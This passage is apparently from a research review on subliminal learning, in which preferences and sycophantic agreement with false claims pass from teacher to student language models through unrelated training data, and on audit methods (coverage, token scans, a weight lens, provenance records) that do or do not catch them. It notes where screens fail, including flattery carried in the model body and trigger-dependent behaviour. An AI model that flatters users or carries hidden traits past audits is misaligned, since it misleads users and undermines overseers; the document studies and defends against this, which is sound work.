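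A measure can easily predict trait transfer by accident. In Madl's language models, preferences for common words tended to pass more strongly than preferences for rare ones, with rank correlations of 0.43 and 0.38 over twelve words each. A rank correlation is 1 when two quantities put the cases in the same order. Even so, the rarity of a suspected word would not justify clearing a dataset.

The steering test that Blank and colleagues used on 16 animals predicted which preferences would pass to the student. Removing the steering vector from the teacher stopped nearly all the transfer, so the test probably measures something that contributes to it. But the auditor must already suspect a trait to test for it, and whether the trait transfers also depends on how the student is trained. Steering made a Qwen model favour peacocks, yet its student had not picked up the preference after two passes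 through the data, though it had after ten.

### Coverage in a small image network

The best screen in Madl's study works on the digit classifier that Kitkana and Arora also used, in which the student learns only from the teacher's spare outputs on random noise. Madl's screen, coverage, asks whether the student's first update points the way the teacher moved:

coverage = (d₀ · u) / ‖d₀‖

Here d₀ is the first update to the student's body, and u is the unit vector pointing from the starting weights to the trained teacher's weights. The auditor needs both sets of weights and the training inputs, but doesn't have to train a student.

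Take an invented model with two weights, in which learning the trait moved the teacher by (3, 4). Then u is (0.6, 0.8). If one dataset gives a first update of (2, 1) and another gives (8, −5), their coverage is

(2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8) / √5 = 0.89

(8 × 0.6 − 5 × 0.8) / √89 = 0.08

The update (8, −5) is more than four times as long, but it is almost perpendicular to the teacher's change. Coverage ignores length, which helped in the experiments, where longer first updates tended to go with less transfer (rank correlation −0.36).

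Real values are much smaller than 0.89 because the body of the digit network has about 267,000 weights, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.002. Coverage still had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with the student's accuracy on digits across 54 kinds of noise, and it separated the 25 kinds that gave more than 30% accuracy from the others with an AUROC of 0.997.

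Madl then predicted the results for five new kinds of noise before training any students on them. The predictions were off by an average of 5.9 percentage points. For high-frequency noise, the accuracy predicted from coverage was 81.5%, and the student reached 82.5%. Madl had expected this noise to pass on little because digits seemed to have smooth shapes, but their edges and pen strokes also contain fine detail, which probably explains the high accuracy.

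Coverage is also part of how the trait transfers in this network. When Madl blended two kinds of noise to raise coverage from 0.012 to 0.042, while keeping the input's overall strength fixed, the student's accuracy rose from 12% to 54%. When teacher and student started from different random weights, the student's first update had no positive overlap with the teacher's change, and its accuracy stayed at chance.

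The argument for coverage depends on the linear approximation behind the shared-weights argument, which becomes less accurate as the teacher moves away from its starting weights. The cosine between the actual first update and the predicted one fell from 0.98 to 0.87 for teachers that had moved further. The argument for coverage is therefore strongest when fine-tuning is short.

### A preference for one word

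Madl fine-tuned teacher language models to favour one word, such as "seven" or "owl", then trained students to match their teachers' next-token probabilities on random text, leaving the favoured word out of the training objective. The students' probability for that word still rose, from about 0.007% to about 50% in a small Pythia model and 60% in a small Qwen model.

The output matrix explains how. A token's score is

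z = w · h

where h is the model's final activation and w is the token's row in the matrix. Related words have similar rows. If training shifts h in a direction that raises the scores of "six", "eight" and "nine", the score of "seven" rises too, although the student never trained on it.

Several interventions support this account. When Madl removed the part of the favoured word's row that it shared with its neighbours' rows, the word's probability in the Pythia student fell from about 50% to below 0.1%. A random edit of the same kind had no effect. Leaving the 100 closest neighbours out of training cut the probability from 49% to 3%, while leaving out 100 equally common but unrelated tokens had no effect. Madl also created the preference without a biased teacher by training a student to give the neighbours more probability, which raised the favoured word's probability to as much as 13%.

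Separately pretrained models develop similar neighbourhoods, so this carrier should not depend on shared starting weights. Pythia and a separately trained sibling shared, on average, about 32 of each word's 40 closest neighbours. When Madl built the student from that sibling, coverage fell from 0.29 to 0.07, but the preference transferred at least as strongly in all eight comparisons. It also transferred to RedPajama-3B, an independently pretrained model with the same tokenizer, where the favoured word reached an average of 58%.

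Coverage should therefore fail here, and it did in Qwen. Madl tested 50 words per model and counted a preference as transferred if the word's probability exceeded 30%. Coverage had an AUROC of 0.94 in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model but 0.49 in Qwen. At a threshold that flagged 20% of the Qwen words that did not transfer, coverage missed 14 of the 20 that did.

In Pythia, coverage predicts transfer but isn't the mechanism behind it, since changing the starting weights lowered coverage but not transfer. Madl can't fully explain why the two are correlated in Pythia but not in Qwen. One reason may be that Qwen uses a single matrix both to read tokens and to score them, while Pythia uses two, but the models also differ in vocabulary and design.

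A screen based on the actual carrier did no better. Madl measured how similar each word's row was to its neighbours' rows. In six matched pairs chosen to differ on this measure, the word with the higher similarity always passed more strongly in Qwen. With 50 words chosen without regard to similarity, however, the measure was useless as a screen, with an AUROC of 0.41 in Qwen and 0.58 in Pythia.

Coverage did work for the narrower task of identifying which teacher had passed on a trait. In a test with six teachers that favoured different words, each student acquired the preference of the teacher whose direction best matched the student's first update. This could help a developer who has several suspected teachers and access to their weights.

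### Scanning the finished student

A one-word preference that escapes screening is easy to find after training. Leaving the word out of the training objective hides it from someone reading the data, but the student can have the preference only if it gives the word a higher probability. Madl's scan looks for that increase without knowing the word:

1. Train several placebo students in the same way, using teachers without the trait. They are the control students for the scan.
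2. Run the suspect student on neutral prompts and score how unusually high each token's probability is compared with the placebos.
3. Take the highest score in the whole vocabulary.
4. Raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold set from the placebos' own highest scores.

The last step sets a threshold that accounts for the size of the vocabulary. The scan records the highest token score from each placebo and puts the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores. About one harmless student in 20 should then exceed it, however many tokens the scan examines. Pythia has about 50,000 tokens, so testing each one separately with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 2,500 of them in a harmless student.

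Two of the 30 placebo students were false positives, a rate of 6.7%. With so few placebos, the true rate could be nearly 20%. Detection was close to perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999 in Pythia and 0.996 in Qwen, even for students that gave the favoured word a probability of only about 0.03%. In the main test, the favoured word was among the top five tokens for every student. In a larger test with 60 students, it was among the top five for 80% of them, and all the misses involved the same word.

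Once the scan has found a word, the developer can remove the preference by editing that word's row. Suppose the row is (3, 1) and the neighbours all point along (1, 0). The edit removes the part along (1, 0) and leaves (0, 1), so shifting the activation towards the neighbours no longer raises the word's score. In Pythia, this removed the preference without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Madl released a tool, distill-lint, that finds raised tokens, checks whether the edit lowers them, applies it if so, and tests the result. It can run with only the student and its base model, but without placebos it has no calibrated false positive rate.

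Ordinary training also raises some words. When Madl compared a released OLMo chat model with its base, the tokens raised most included "always", "often", "usually" and "avoid", which reflect the cautious style of an assistant. The placebos therefore need the same kind of ordinary training as the suspect student. Otherwise, the scan will mainly detect that style.

The repair depends on finding the right word. Madl tried to block unknown preferences by making all the output rows less alike, but this ruined the model's predictions of ordinary text before it stopped the transfer. Storing the weights in a 16-bit format throughout training reduced the word's probability from 51% to 4% in Pythia and from 79% to 16% in Qwen. Standard mixed-precision training, which keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, gave no protection.

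### Does the scan work for number lists?

Students trained on number lists are harder to scan, because the word that gains the most probability may name a trait related to the teacher's. In 56% of Zhao and Zhong's cases, a related trait gained more than the teacher's own. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* when they ranked 30 possible answers by their gain in probability. The teacher's own trait ranked first for only one of 30 students when gains were measured against a neutral student. It ranked first for five when they were measured against the base model, and "hawk" could gain more than "eagle".

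Their alternative, the weight lens, examines the LoRA update directly. For each candidate word, it takes the direction v that represents the word in the base model and measures how much of the update writes along it:

score = Σ ‖vᵀΔW‖²

The sum is over the updates ΔW to the matrices that write into the model's activations. The auditor can compute it from only the updates and the base model, without running the student.

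Amjith and colleagues tested the lens on a Qwen model trained on 100,000 number lists per teacher. Among 12,688 English words, the trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. The misses were closely related words, such as "kitten" for the cat students and "turquoise" for one teal student. The scores also separated 54 students with a trait from ten neutral ones almost perfectly. This is stronger evidence about the standard experiment than Madl's scan provides. None of the neutral students triggered a false alarm, but with only ten of them, the false positive rate could still be up to 26%.

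The lens detects the subject of a trait more reliably than the attitude toward it. Students of a teacher told to hate cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of a cat-loving teacher (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). Every teacher in the study got its trait from a prompt, and every trait was a concept with a name. If a trait is a way of behaving, there may be no such word for the lens to find.

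### Flattery that depends on the claim

The flattery that Madl passed from a billion-parameter Gemma teacher to its student is a trait of that kind. The teacher agreed with users' factual claims, true or false, but answered other questions neutrally. A model can seem to flatter users simply because it has become more likely to say "yes", so Madl compared the change on false claims with the change on true ones:

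transfer = change in agreement on false claims − change in agreement on true claims

If agreement rises by 6 nats on false claims and 1 nat on true ones, the difference is 5 nats. A rise of 4 nats on both gives a difference of zero.

By this measure, the student acquired about 0.63 of the teacher's effect (0.60 to 0.67 over three seeds) without training on words of agreement or correction. It rarely used words of agreement when no one had made a claim, so it had not just learned to say "yes".

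The flattery was carried mainly by the model's body rather than its output matrix. Also leaving out the neighbours of the agreement words reduced the effect only to 0.59, whereas the same step had nearly eliminated the one-word preferences. Training only the body passed on 0.66 of the effect, compared with at most 0.21 for training only the output matrix. Madl also swapped parts between finished models. The student's body kept the flattery when combined with the base model's output matrix, but the student's output matrix had almost no effect when combined with the base model's body.

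Each of the earlier tests failed on this student. The scan flagged the student as unusual, but no single token represented the flattery, and editing the rows of the most raised tokens left the flattery unchanged. On the same Gemma model, the scan correctly identified a planted word. Coverage was about 0.06, well above that of a random direction, but it hardly varied between datasets and did not predict how much flattery would transfer. Removing the part of the student's update that lay along the teacher's direction left 80–88% of the effect, so coverage measures only a small part of what carries this trait, and the rest is unknown. Madl reports that the study's audits of finished models also missed behaviour that depended on a hidden trigger.

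These failures matter most to an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. An auditor who suspects flattery can state false claims and count how often the student agrees, which is close to how Madl measured it. Madl didn't try model diffing or a monitor with a direction for flattery, either of which might have detected the change.

### How far the evidence supports the carrier map

The image-network result is well supported for a network of that size, because it was tested with many kinds of noise and against predictions made in advance. The language-model evidence is narrower. It comes from one author and mostly from models with up to about four billion parameters, and the flattery test used only about 20 facts. The output-matrix edit also worked in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, but Madl tried only one word on that model.

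The training data also differs from that of the standard experiment. Leaving out "seven" still leaves "six" and "eight", and the flattery prompts still contain claims for the student to agree with. Madl checked the word result on number lists by giving a Pythia teacher a favourite digit and leaving that digit out of the student's objective. The digit's probability rose to 1.7%, about 110 times its starting value, and editing the digit's row in the output matrix removed the increase. The output matrix can therefore carry a preference through number lists, but the effect was small.

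Madl tested the main claim within a single language model, Pythia, by attaching a set of outputs with fixed random weights and training the student only on those. With this change, shared starting weights gave stronger transfer in all 16 versions, and coverage again partly predicted the order of the results, with a rank correlation of 0.53. This supports the idea that moving the carrier changes which test works. But the favoured word reached only 4.8% with shared weights and 1.6% without, and the confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.07 to 0.83.

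Other researchers explain transfer with a single mechanism, such as a steering vector or the divergence tokens described in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, which make up about 5–18% of all tokens. For one-word preferences, Madl's results are compatible with a steering vector, because a single shift in the final activation accounted for 99.5% of the variation across tokens in how much their scores rose. On this reading, the body produces the shift and the output matrix determines which words it favours.

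The results for the image network are more disputed. Li and colleagues conclude that transfer strictly requires shared starting weights and passes only through the body. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) found that transfer still occurs with new random weights in the hidden layers, and even with a different architecture, as long as the output layers are compatible. Madl responds that different experiments use different carriers. This is plausible, and the random-output experiment gives it some support, but it is hard to disprove because any conflicting result can be assigned to another carrier. The explanation would be much stronger if it could identify a new trait's carrier before training. Madl has no test that does this, so the map is most useful for interpreting a result once an auditor suspects a particular trait.

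### Matching the test to what the auditor has

For unknown traits, and for behaviour that depends on the situation, Madl recommends controlling the teacher, the data and the training objective instead of relying on tests of the finished model. Useful records include the teacher's base model, its prompts and fine-tuning, and any model that judged or selected the data. With these records, an auditor can question the teacher directly, since the trait is usually stronger there than in the student, and can trace the teacher's other datasets if a problem appears later.

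Neither records nor a base model different from the student's can prove that a teacher is harmless. In Madl's experiments, one-word preferences passed between separately pretrained models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* also cites work in which traits passed between different models when the requests covered a broad range of subjects.

The table assumes that the auditor has controls for the tests that need them. An auditor who also has the teacher's weights can compute coverage, but should not use a low value to rule out trait transfer in a language model.

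| What the auditor has | Usable tests | What a clean result rules out | When records are the better safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | Filters and word counts; PHLE, with any suitable base model | Open statements of the trait, and strong signs of the specific traits tested | When the auditor has no suspected trait, or no answers from known sources for calibration |
| Data and base model | Training students and controls; SALVE; gradients, which gave Hadley and Gultepe a signal for steered teachers but not prompted ones | Transfer of the traits tested, with the recipes tried; SALVE alone rules out little | When other people will train on the data, or fine-tuning gave the teacher its trait |
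| Checkpoints | Trait directions; the probability of the trait's name; behavioural tests | Large increases in the listed traits during this run, if the calibration fits the model | When the starting model may already have the trait, or nobody has listed it |
| Finished student, with its base model | Questions under several prompts; the token scan; the weight lens; model diffing | The behaviours tested, under the prompts tried; the scan also covers clear one-word preferences | When the behaviour may depend on an unknown cue, or the base model is suspect |
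| Several datasets from one teacher | STIFLE, followed by questions about any subject it reveals | Very little, unless the same procedure finds a trait planted on purpose | When the datasets may come from different teachers, or the trait may pass through only one of them |
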